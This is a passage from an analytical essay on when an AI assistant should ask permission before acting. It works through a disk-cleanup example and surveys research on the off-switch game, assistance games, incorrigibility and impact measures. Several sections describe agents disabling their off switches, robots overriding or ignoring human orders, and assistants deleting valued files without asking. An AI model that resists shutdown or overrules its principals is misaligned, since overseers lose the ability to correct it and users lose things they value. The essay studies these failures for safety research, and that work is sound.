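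The strong reading, that the assistant must predict in each case what *this* principal would care about, doesn't follow either. The rule needs a prediction of how likely people are to object, but the maker could supply it in a table compiled from surveys. The table might say, for example, that 2% of customers object to losing an old phone backup and one in ten thousand to losing a browser cache. It could also list the average loss for each type of file and the average inconvenience of a question. The assistant could then apply the formula without knowing anything about Dana. This fits the middle reading, because people made the value judgments in the table beforehand.

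The table could be right for the customers as a whole and still wrong for Dana. Suppose that of every thousand customers who would mind losing the backup, 999 would lose 20 and one would lose 500. The average loss is 20.48, well below the break-even figure of 50. If the assistant can't tell the customers apart, deleting silently is the best policy for them as a group. To get Dana's case right, the assistant needs some evidence that she is the exception. The case for the strong reading therefore depends on how common such exceptions are and how much they lose, which are empirical questions.

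On a narrow task, the exceptions may be too few to matter. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) studied whether a principal should hand decisions over to an agent at all. They found that handing over every possible decision requires nearly perfect agreement in values, but handing over one kind of decision can be worthwhile despite significant disagreement if the agent is well enough informed.

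### The off-switch game

The same formula, without the cost of asking, appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known argument about whether AI systems would let people turn them off. In the paper, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take the action it is considering immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. These options correspond to deleting Dana's file, leaving it alone and asking her.

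They calculate the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the robot proceed when the action is worth *U* to them. A perfectly rational human always allows an action with a positive *U* and always stops one with a negative *U*. In that case π(*U*) · *U* equals max(*U*, 0), and Δ is the value of asking with *c* = 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the parallel with the value of information themselves, since the human's decision reveals whether *U* is positive or negative.

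With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. So the robot should be willing to wait even if it is very confident that its action is good. This is reassuring about the off switch, but it doesn't help an assistant choose which questions to ask. An assistant that followed this rule would ask Dana whenever it had the slightest doubt about one of the six thousand steps. It has a reason to take some of those steps without asking only if asking has a downside.

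The result also depends on an assumption that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly: the human knows the action's utility and the robot doesn't. But Dana might have forgotten that the recordings are in the backup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

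To allow for human error, they assume that the human sometimes chooses wrongly but is less likely to do so when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

π′(*U*) measures how much more willing the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random. If the robot is confident and the human judges badly, the second term is larger and the robot does better by not waiting for the human.

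This model of error assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The evidence about permission prompts is less favorable, since someone who approves every prompt out of habit will approve the disastrous one too. Suppose Dana would lose 500, always approves the harmless deletions, and catches harmful ones only as often as Anthropic's hired testers did. At the testers' early rate of 17%, the value of asking first falls from 8.8 to 0.5. At their later rate of 5%, it is −0.7, which is worse for her than leaving the backup alone and slightly worse than deleting it without asking.

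### When the assistant is wrongly certain

If the assistant is certain of *U*, then E[max(*U*, 0)] and max(E[*U*], 0) are equal. The question can't change the assistant's decision, so the value of asking is −*c*. That value is correct if the assistant knows what Dana wants, but the calculation gives the same value if the assistant is certain and mistaken.

Suppose an assistant is sure that nobody wants a six-year-old phone backup. It values deleting the file without asking at 10 and asking first at 9, so it deletes the file, and Dana loses the recordings. The assistant calculated correctly from what it believed. Asking would have corrected that belief, but the assistant was too sure of it to see any value in asking.

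This can happen even when the assistant isn't completely certain. With a possible loss of 500, it should ask whenever the chance that Dana minds is above 0.2%. If the true chance is 2% and the assistant estimates 0.1%, it will delete the file without asking. That error of 1.9 percentage points leaves Dana 9 worse off on average, nearly the whole value of the deletion.

Making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants would lead it to ask more questions, but many of them would be needless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who added this extra uncertainty to the robot in the off-switch game. The robot became more willing to wait, but it was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excessive uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

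Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when they put more effort into reasoning. That would be fine if the models had worked out what the user wanted, but some of their confidence was probably misplaced, because they were worse than the researchers' own system at judging whether a question would help.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, that was partly about how an assistant might stop asking too soon. Russell argued that an AI should never be absolutely certain of something false about human preferences, unless its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. As long as it could still learn more, it would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky replied that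 an AI stops investigating before it reaches certainty, once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering.

They were discussing very powerful systems that might resist being shut down, but both positions fit the formula. If asking has no downside and the principal answers correctly, a question has some value whenever the assistant doubts whether to act. Once asking has a downside, the assistant will stop while it still has doubts, and earlier answers may have reduced those doubts for bad reasons. If Dana cheerfully approves the deletion of a thousand cache files, the assistant may conclude that she isn't sentimental about old data and lower its estimate for the backup from 2% to 0.1%. More questions about caches would make it even surer, and if its model of Dana doesn't account for her father's voice, it won't know what else to ask.

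## Choosing which of many possible concerns to ask about

Dana will put up with a few questions, but her disk holds hundreds of things she might want a say about. The formula for the value of asking can score any single question once somebody has thought of it, but the assistant must also come up with the questions and decide which few are worth asking. Researchers' exact models of this choice usually give the assistant a list of possible concerns to choose from.

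### Asking which side effects are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that can ask its user which side effects are acceptable. In the main example, the robot has to turn off a switch in an office as quickly as it safely can. On the quickest route, it crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. On other routes, it has to push a box aside or open a door, and only the user knows whether the boxes hold anything fragile.

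The robot's model describes the office by its *features*, such as whether the carpet is clean, where each box stands and whether each door is open. A feature is *free* if the robot knows it may change it, *locked* if it knows it may not, and *unknown* otherwise. The robot's own position is free, because it can't reach the switch without moving. The carpet, boxes and doors are unknown. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise, so a poorly chosen question may slow the robot down but won't lead it to ruin the carpet.

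The robot first works out which unknown features could affect its plans. It plans as if it could change them all, and the best plan crosses the carpet, so it adds the carpet to a list of relevant features. It then supposes that the user has refused the carpet, and plans again. Now the best plan moves the first box and opens the second door, so it adds both to the list. If the first box is off limits too, the robot would move the second box, so it adds that as well. If it can't move either box, it would walk around all the boxes and go through the same door. The best plan never involves the third box or the third door, whatever the user refuses, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. The four features on the list allow 16 combinations of refusals, but the robot can skip planning for 11 of them because a plan it has already found respects those refusals.

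Dana's assistant could shorten its list this way. If clearing caches would free all the space she needs, the assistant doesn't have to ask about the phone backup, and it can work this out without knowing anything about her father.

### Choosing questions by regret

The shortened list may still be too long to ask about in full. Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the user once, to ask about at most *k* features. For each set of features it could ask about, the robot calculates how much worse it could do, under the least favorable answers, than if it had asked about a different set. It then chooses the set for which this worst-case difference is smallest, a rule known as *minimax regret*.

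In symbols, let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best plan open to the robot if it asks about the features in *q* and the user would in fact allow changes to those in *c*. The robot chooses the *q* that makes this quantity smallest:

max over *q*′ and *c* of [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)],

where *q*′ is any other set of the same size.

Suppose Dana's assistant is trying to free as much space as possible, can ask her about only one of three items, and won't delete anything without her permission.

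| Item it asks about | Worst case | Space it misses out on |
|---|---|---|
| Phone backup, 11 GB | She refuses, but would have given up the photographs | 8 GB |
| Second set of photographs, 8 GB | She refuses, but would have given up the backup | 11 GB |
| Old video project, 5 GB | She refuses, but would have given up the backup | 11 GB |

The assistant should ask about the backup. It can decide this without estimating how likely Dana is to agree or how much she would mind losing anything, which will appeal to anyone who hopes to do without a value model. It chooses the backup only because the backup is large. If the backup took up one gigabyte, the assistant would ask about the photographs instead, but the voice messages would still be safe because it would have no permission to touch them. This rule prevents missed questions about anything on the assistant's list, but it frees less disk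 space, since the assistant also leaves alone many files Dana would have been happy to lose.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty for crossing any other square, so permission to cross carpets was often useful. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. They also tested a greedy method that adds features to the question one plan at a time. In one small example, the greedy method selects the two carpets on the best route, although replacing one of them with a carpet elsewhere would make a better question. Their algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four out of ten carpets that mattered. When it could ask about almost all of them, any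 method did well. Careful selection therefore helps most when, as in Dana's situation, there are many concerns and room to ask about only some of them.

The wording of the question matters too. A user might not want a door left open but might be happy for the robot to open it and close it again. Permission to leave the door open would save the robot only one step, so it does better to ask about the carpet.

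In this work the robot always had a safe route to fall back on. The same researchers dropped that assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, where the robot tries to find a safe plan, or prove that there isn't one, with the fewest questions on average. To calculate that average, the robot needs to know how likely the user is to give each answer. Those probabilities are already a small model of the user's values, even if there is only one for each carpet and box.

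Even the first version relies on people's judgments about what matters. The robot starts with a complete model of the office's features and how each action affects them. A real robot would also stir up dust, wear down the floor and use electricity. If its designers counted all of these as unknown features, it couldn't move without asking. They leave such effects out, or declare them free to change, because they expect nobody to object. This fits the middle reading, with the designers supplying the judgment.

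### Asking when the question comes up

Zhang's robot asks before it sets out. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues let the assistant ask in the middle of the job. They used *assistance games*. As *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes these games, an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, which the assistant doesn't know at first. Asking is one of the assistant's possible actions, so it can weigh asking a question against continuing the work.

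In one of their kitchen examples, a robot making an apple pie may find worms in an apple, and it doesn't know whether the person would want that apple put in the trash or the compost. A robot that had to learn everything before starting would ask about compost even if all the apples turned out to be sound. The assistance robot picks up the apple first and asks only if it finds worms. In another example, the person is at work and can't say which filling they want, so the robot makes the crust and leaves the filling until they come home. Dana's assistant could likewise clear the caches while she makes lunch and save its questions for afterwards.

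The robot in an assistance game starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have. In the worm example, these cover a preference for the trash and one for the compost. Suppose the person wants the bad apples for their chickens. The robot's model doesn't include that possibility, so the robot assigns no value to finding out about it.

When both possibilities are on the list, a question can settle what watching the person might not. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an action can leave a robot unsure which of two goals a person has, even if the person acts perfectly rationally, because the action may be a best choice under both. For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana cares about her captions, and then sees her delete the set of photographs without them. If she cares, she would certainly delete that set. If she doesn't,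 she might have deleted either, so there was a 50% chance of her choosing that one. The probability that she cares rises to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The assistant would need several more observations like this to become nearly sure, but Dana could settle the matter by answering one question. The assistant can ask that question only if its model includes captions.

### Concerns missing from the list

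*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model leaves out that effect. The robot has no uncertainty about whether the owner minds a dirty rug, so none of the methods for choosing questions would lead it to ask. The paper studies learning from the user's feedback and changing the robot's surroundings as remedies.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a more extreme example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, so it asks people what that colour is, and they say red. It never asks whether they want paperclips, because it has no doubt about that. In a milder version, the AI thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It can ask sensible questions about colours and office supplies, and the answers will make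 some of these options more likely than others. But if people want none of them, the AI can't learn that from any answer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, explains why. If θ is a possible set of preferences, then after an answer *a*,

P(θ | *a*) = P(*a* | θ) P(θ) / P(*a*).

Leaving a concern off the list amounts to giving zero probability to every set of preferences θ that includes it. If P(θ) is zero before the principal answers, it is still zero afterwards.

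A wrong list also has effects when the principal gives orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who gives a robot an order at every step, sometimes the wrong one. The robot uses these orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature, then takes the action that scores best on its estimates, even if the person ordered something else. If it has the right features, the robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to overrule only the mistaken orders.

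In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the person normally cared about ten features. When the robot's list left some of them out, it disobeyed more than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. When the list included extra features that the person didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still eventually achieved the best possible results. The researchers concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

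Three files on Dana's disk show why a short list makes an assistant disobedient. Suppose it scores files for deletion by a weighted sum of size and age, and has to choose between these:

- the phone backup, 11 GB and six years old
- a video project, 6 GB and four years old
- a game, 1 GB and two years old

This time Dana remembers the voice messages and tells the assistant to delete the video project. Whatever weights the assistant gives to size and age, the project's score is halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both. The assistant concludes that Dana has made a mistake, and it may well delete the backup instead. If its list also included "contains personal messages", it could interpret her order as a wish to free a lot of space without losing any messages.

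Milli and colleagues found a way for the robot to detect that its list of features might be too short. It obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its features could explain. If too few fit, it goes on obeying. In their simulations, this made the robot more useful when features were missing and did no harm when none were. But Dana has given her assistant only one instruction, to free up some space, and size and age explain that well. Even if the assistant detected a gap, it wouldn't know what to ask about.

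*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that a robot can pass this check and still be wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In the paper's example, the robot can't tell two actions apart and records both as the same one. The person always chooses the better action, and the robot always predicts this correctly, but when it acts for itself it always performs the worse one. Dana's assistant could make this mistake with her photographs. If she always deletes the copies without captions, and it records only that she "deleted one of two identical sets", it could predict her choices perfectly and still delete the copies with captions.

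Carey also showed that a robot can be uncertain about what a person wants and still not listen to them. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action either way, so nothing the person tells it can change its mind. In 5% of all cases, the error occurs and the risky action is actually worth −50, which alone lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the average result is negative whatever they do.

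Asking a question has zero value for this robot under the formula for the value of asking. Letting the person order it to shut down doesn't help if the robot can ignore the order. If its designers force it to obey, the person can get an average of 0.9. Carey's example has a sign error rather than a missing concern, but he argues that a mistake in the robot's starting beliefs could cause the same problem. He wrote that a system would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter" to avoid every such mistake. He thought reasoning about every possible set of values was impractical, and preferred a small shutdown mechanism that engineers could check separately.

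### Letting a language model write the list

In 2017, designers had to write such lists by hand. A language model can now suggest hundreds of things that people hate to lose, including photographs, letters, licence keys and recordings of dead relatives. If extra concerns do as little harm as they did in Milli and colleagues' simulations, the model should suggest as many as it can, and the assistant can drop those that don't affect its plans. This is a good reply to the claim that the assistant's list will always have serious gaps.

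But extra concerns would do more harm on Dana's laptop than they did in the simulations. The simulated person gave an order at every step, so the robot never had to decide what to ask. Dana's assistant must choose, because it can ask about only a few of the concerns on its list. If the model badly underestimates the chance that she minds losing the voice messages, the assistant will delete them without asking, just as it would if that concern weren't on the list. A long list doesn't help unless its probabilities are roughly right.

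In an exchange with Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell responded to the complaint that designers would still have to write the rule for learning values. He said that someone who can't guess the square root of a huge number makes real progress by writing a program that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning what people want is almost certainly much simpler than everything people want. But he argued that if the rule learns the wrong thing, it doesn't help that the AI learned it by studying people. A language model has this problem if it learns a bad estimate of how much people care about old recordings from human writing.

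We have some evidence about how well language models choose their own questions. *Assistance with Large Language Models* trained GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly and ask what the user meant by vague ones, which made its answers more accurate. But a vague question hints to the model that something is missing, whereas a large file with a meaningless name gives no hint that it contains voice messages.

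Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household tasks are closer to Dana's case because the language model had to come up with its own guesses. But the overall score for satisfied preferences doesn't distinguish preferences the model never thought of from those it considered and decided not to ask about, and only the first would count against the reply. A better test would record every guess the model makes, including those it rejects, and compare them with what real users later say they cared about.

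The assistant could also ask Dana, "Is there anything on here that you'd hate to lose?" Zhang's robot can't ask a question like this, because it can ask only about features it already has. Dana still remembers the voice messages, though she may have forgotten that they're in the backup. If she mentions them, the assistant can look for them, even though they weren't on its list. So the objection about missing concerns is much weaker against an assistant that can ask open questions and understand the answers.

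The answer to an open question still depends on what comes to Dana's mind. Zhang and colleagues designed their robot to ask about particular features because users often lack the time, patience or foresight to mention everything that matters, and may wrongly assume that the robot has common sense about cats and vases. If the assistant asks Dana while she is making lunch, she may well tell it only not to touch her photos.

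## Asking before irreversible or high-impact actions

An assistant could try to avoid guessing at Dana's concerns by doing small, reversible things freely and asking before it does anything large or hard to undo. People follow a similar rule at work. A new employee might tidy a shelf without asking but wouldn't throw out a filing cabinet. Whether anyone can recover a deleted file looks like a fact about computers, so the rule seems to need no model of Dana's values.

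*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an AI agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation, and an irreversible step early in a job can rule out later corrections.

The formula for the value of asking supports the rule. Suppose that instead of deleting the phone backup, the assistant moves it to online storage for a month, and that getting it back would be as much trouble for Dana as answering two questions. If there is a 2% chance that she minds, her expected loss is 0.04 times the trouble of answering one question, so asking isn't worth it. If the assistant deletes the only copy and her loss would equal the trouble of answering 500 questions, the same 2% chance gives an expected loss of 10, so it should ask.

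It is harder to say which of the assistant's six thousand steps are reversible. Moving a file to the recycle bin is easy to undo, but on most computers it frees no space until someone empties the bin. Nobody can exactly undo clearing a browser's cache, because the browser will download the current versions of the pages. People call that step reversible because hardly anyone wants the old versions back, though someone whose cache held the last copy of a page no longer online might disagree.

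### What counts as high-impact?

In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment, several people argued over whether an AI could follow such a rule before it knew what people want. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought a well-motivated system would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until then.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, asked how the system could tell which actions were high-impact before it had a utility function. He thought that even "reversible" depended on one. No one can reverse all the consequences of an action, so people who call an action reversible must mean that they can restore whatever they valued and lost. If Dana's assistant deletes a file and restores it from a copy, the file may have a new creation date. Dana wouldn't care, but a man who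 needed the original date for his lawsuit would consider the damage permanent.

Dai conceded that a system that was only slightly uncertain about values could avoid every action that any of its likely utility functions counted as irreversible and high-impact. But if the system was very uncertain, almost any action might count, and an assistant would again have to ask Dana about everything.

Alexander Turner, who was then working on a measure of impact, replied that this was true only in a technical sense, because one can always invent a utility function that rates a harmless action as a disaster. He believed he had a sensible notion of low impact that assumed practically nothing about the true utility function: the system should avoid changing how well it could achieve various goals. He said that this had worked in his unpublished experiments, even for random or simple goals. He granted that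 it would probably still lose some things that people value for complicated reasons, but he expected those losses to be negligible because what is objectively mild is usually mild by human standards too. Dana's backup may be an exception, since deleting one old file out of thousands is mild by most objective standards.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) sets out the method, called *attainable utility preservation*. A goal's attainable utility is the highest total score an agent could expect if it pursued that goal from now on. Besides its main task, the agent has a set of *auxiliary goals*, which it uses only for comparison. Before acting, it estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. Any difference between the two estimates incurs a penalty.

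A robot that breaks an expensive machine in a factory becomes less able to make many kinds of product. Even if its designers forgot to tell it that they care about the machine, the damage will show up as a reduced ability to achieve almost any set of goals that involves the factory. Turner and his co-authors hoped that an agent that preserved its ability to achieve arbitrary goals would usually also preserve its ability to achieve the goal its designers should have given it.

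In symbols, let *s* be the current situation, *a* the action and ∅ doing nothing. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the attainable utility of auxiliary goal *i* after the action. Then

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The agent divides this by Scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), its total ability to achieve those goals if it does nothing, so that the units don't matter. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the main task, the agent maximises

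*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose Dana's assistant has three auxiliary goals, each of which assigns arbitrary scores to arrangements of her disk. The attainable utilities in the table are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Clear a cache | Delete the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.6 | 8 |
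| 3 | 6 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |

The scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24, so the scaled penalties are 0.025 for the cache and 0.25 for the backup. Suppose clearing the cache earns a reward of 0.1 and deleting the backup earns 0.2. With λ = 1, clearing the cache scores 0.075 and deleting the backup scores −0.05, so the assistant clears the cache and keeps the backup. With λ = 0.5, the score for deleting the backup rises to 0.075, so the assistant deletes it too.

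The published method makes an agent refrain from an action, but the same calculation could be used to decide when to ask about one. If the assistant asked whenever the scaled penalty exceeded 0.1, it would ask about the backup but not the cache, without knowing anything about Dana's father.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, as in the third row for the cache. An agent that people are about to switch off can achieve almost nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its attainable utility. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

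Even the full penalty can miss a delayed effect. For example, an agent's only auxiliary goal might give it one point for every step it stays on, with each step's point worth 0.996 times the previous one. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. People will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch during its first two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so its attainable utility is 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. To correct this, the agent has to compare disabling the switch and then doing nothing with doing nothing at all. It would stay on in the first case and be switched off in the second, so the penalty rises to about 250.

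### Tests on small grids and in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could push a crate into a corner and get it stuck, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, put a vase it had just rescued back on a conveyor belt to break, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. The researchers gave the agent 30 auxiliary goals, each made by assigning random scores to every situation.

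An agent without the penalty failed the tests with the crate, the person and the off switch. The full method, which looked several steps ahead, passed all five tests. A simpler version that didn't plan ahead failed only the off-switch test, because that test involved a delayed effect. Five random auxiliary goals, far fewer than the tests used, were enough to protect the crate. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Finishing ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals, and the penalty for that outweighed the reward.

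Success on a grid with a few dozen possible states didn't show that the method would work in larger environments. SafeLife, a game designed for studying side effects, has billions of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warned that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. The game takes place on a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers also record how much the agent disturbs patterns of green cells, but it earns no points for leaving them alone.

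In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave the agent a single auxiliary goal. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The researchers then compared the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

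| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells (easy) | about the same | about 75% |

The results are uneven, and the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. On the three tasks without random growth, a crude penalty for any change to the starting grid often protected the green cells better but led to less reward. On the task with random growth, it usually led to no reward. The researchers expected more auxiliary goals to help, but using four or eight worked badly. Raising λ somewhat made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

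Still, this is evidence for Turner's reply to Dai. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, and its auxiliary goal was close to meaningless, yet it usually did much less damage. An assistant that knew nothing about Dana might likewise avoid wrecking her file system or cutting off her internet connection, because either would affect almost any goal.

The game scored all disturbances to green patterns by the same rule, so it did not test the kind of distinction Dana's case depends on, between two equally large files, one worthless and the other containing a recording of a dead man's voice. There is no particular reason to expect a random goal to favour the recording.

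### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind had already developed a related measure, which compares the situations an agent could still bring about. A simple test of reversibility checks whether the agent could return to one particular situation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this test gives an agent the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. On Dana's laptop, the test would treat losing one blurred photograph the same as losing her whole collection.

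*Relative reachability* considers every possible situation *x* instead. Let *R*(*s*; *x*) measure how easily the agent could get from *s* to *x*, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it never could. If *s* is the actual situation, *s*′ the one for comparison, and *N* the number of possible situations, the penalty is

(1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over every *x*. The formula resembles attainable utility preservation with one goal for each situation the agent might want to reach, except that it counts only losses. In one test, an agent had to move a box out of its way. It couldn't exactly undo either of its options, but pushing the box into a corner ruled out many more situations than pushing it to the side. Relative reachability led it to take the slightly longer and safer route, while the simple test didn't.

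The choice of *s*′ also affects what the agent does. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with the starting situation, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because eating is irreversible. When they instead compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent rescued a vase from a belt to earn a reward, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted. They avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

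### Planets and people

All these measures can rate one change as larger than another regardless of whether people care about it. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a very powerful AI that has to make two strawberries identical at the cellular level. The AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. A system that minimized only physical impact might accept everyone's death if this helped keep the planets on course.

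Armstrong concluded that "large" and "dangerous" have to be defined by human values. He also thought a system that had learned those values well enough would already be nearly aligned. Shah agreed that neither word is independent of human values but called this a weak conclusion, because any superintelligent AI would know something about what people value. He had in mind a system that acts as a well-motivated human assistant would, which requires some knowledge of values but not a complete account of them.

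The orbit example applies less directly to attainable utility preservation, which doesn't measure displaced mass. The death of everyone on Earth would greatly change what an AI could achieve, if only because nobody would be left to help or stop it. A slightly different orbit in a billion years would change very little, particularly if the AI gives less weight to the distant future. So the method might well handle Armstrong's case correctly.

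An earlier example of Armstrong's fits that method better. An AI can turn on a green, red or blue light, or take a fourth option that either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Its makers can't remember which. Most people would call the war high-impact and the light low-impact. But under a utility function that treats a yellow light as an unimaginable catastrophe, starting the war is the cautious choice. Armstrong agreed that this utility function is stupid, but his point was that someone has to exclude it, which requires saying which utility functions are reasonable. Turner's experiments suggest that random goals seldom produce anything so perverse, but they don't show that such goals will be sensitive to everything people find important.

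### Decisions for the designer and decisions about Dana

Both measures depend on how the designers describe the world. Other researchers studying impact measures worried that in the real world, random goals would mostly concern the positions of air molecules. An assistant that tracked every molecule would find enormous effects in everything it did. So would one that could foresee how a different route to work changes which people meet and have children. Designers can leave molecules out of the description in advance.

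The designers of Dana's assistant would probably describe her disk as a collection of files. If they instead described it as a string of bits that the assistant can rewrite at will, every arrangement of the disk would be reachable from every other, including those that contain the voice messages. Relative reachability without a time discount would then count deleting the messages as no loss, even though in practice nobody knows the bits needed to recreate them once the recording is gone. Designers can easily decide in advance, for all users, to describe files as things people can lose, but that wouldn't distinguish "temp_export" from other temporary folders.

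The comparison with doing nothing is also mostly up to the designer. On a laptop, leaving a file alone rarely hurts anyone. The choice is harder for a self-driving car on a winding road, because doing nothing means a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues note, a car judged against doing nothing would get no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better comparison, and the car's designers could choose it once for every passenger. If a full disk was about to stop Dana from saving something important, her assistant might have to choose the comparison itself, since leaving everything alone would also harm her.

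Designers have the most freedom with the auxiliary goals. They can use random ones, which protect whatever many goals depend on, or add goals that people commonly have. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean up and use factory equipment, then using those tasks as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. The maker of Dana's assistant could likewise add the goal of being able to play every family recording on the disk. That would protect the voice messages if the assistant recognised them as family recordings.

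Krakovna and her colleagues make a similar suggestion for relative reachability. People often care much more about being able to reach some situations than others, so the penalty could give each situation its own weight, and the agent might learn these weights from human feedback. Using the same weights for every user would be a value judgment by the designer, consistent with the middle reading. An assistant that adjusted them for Dana would have the kind of value model that the strong reading requires.

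An assistant might infer some of those weights without asking. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier method by Shah and others that treats the state of the world as evidence of what people want. If a room is full of unbroken vases, people must have taken care not to break them. The captions on Dana's photographs are good evidence of this kind, because she typed them. The backup's survival for six years is weaker evidence, because thousands of files she forgot about have survived too.

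The threshold has the same weakness as any other fixed threshold. A designer can tune λ, or the penalty level at which the assistant asks, until it asks a reasonable number of questions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents and adjusts λ automatically based on how often things go wrong, but someone must still define what counts as going wrong. In the example with three auxiliary goals, a threshold of 0.1 would also make the assistant ask about an equally large backup of a phone whose contents Dana had copied elsewhere and didn't want.

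One participant in the online discussion suspected that a workable impact measure would need about as much human input as learning people's values directly, in which case designers might as well do that. Another answered that an impact measure can be useful even if it involves value judgments, so long as it is easier to design than a full account of human values. Armstrong thought it was easier. People disagree about morality far more than they disagree about whether a careful machine should preserve the vases or the air currents in a room.

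### Undo checks for language-model agents

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies a language-model agent's actions by reversibility before the agent starts work, based on the tools it has. It counts an action as irreversible if nothing could compensate for it or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. That definition is sensible, but whether a rebooking fee is prohibitively expensive depends on the traveller.

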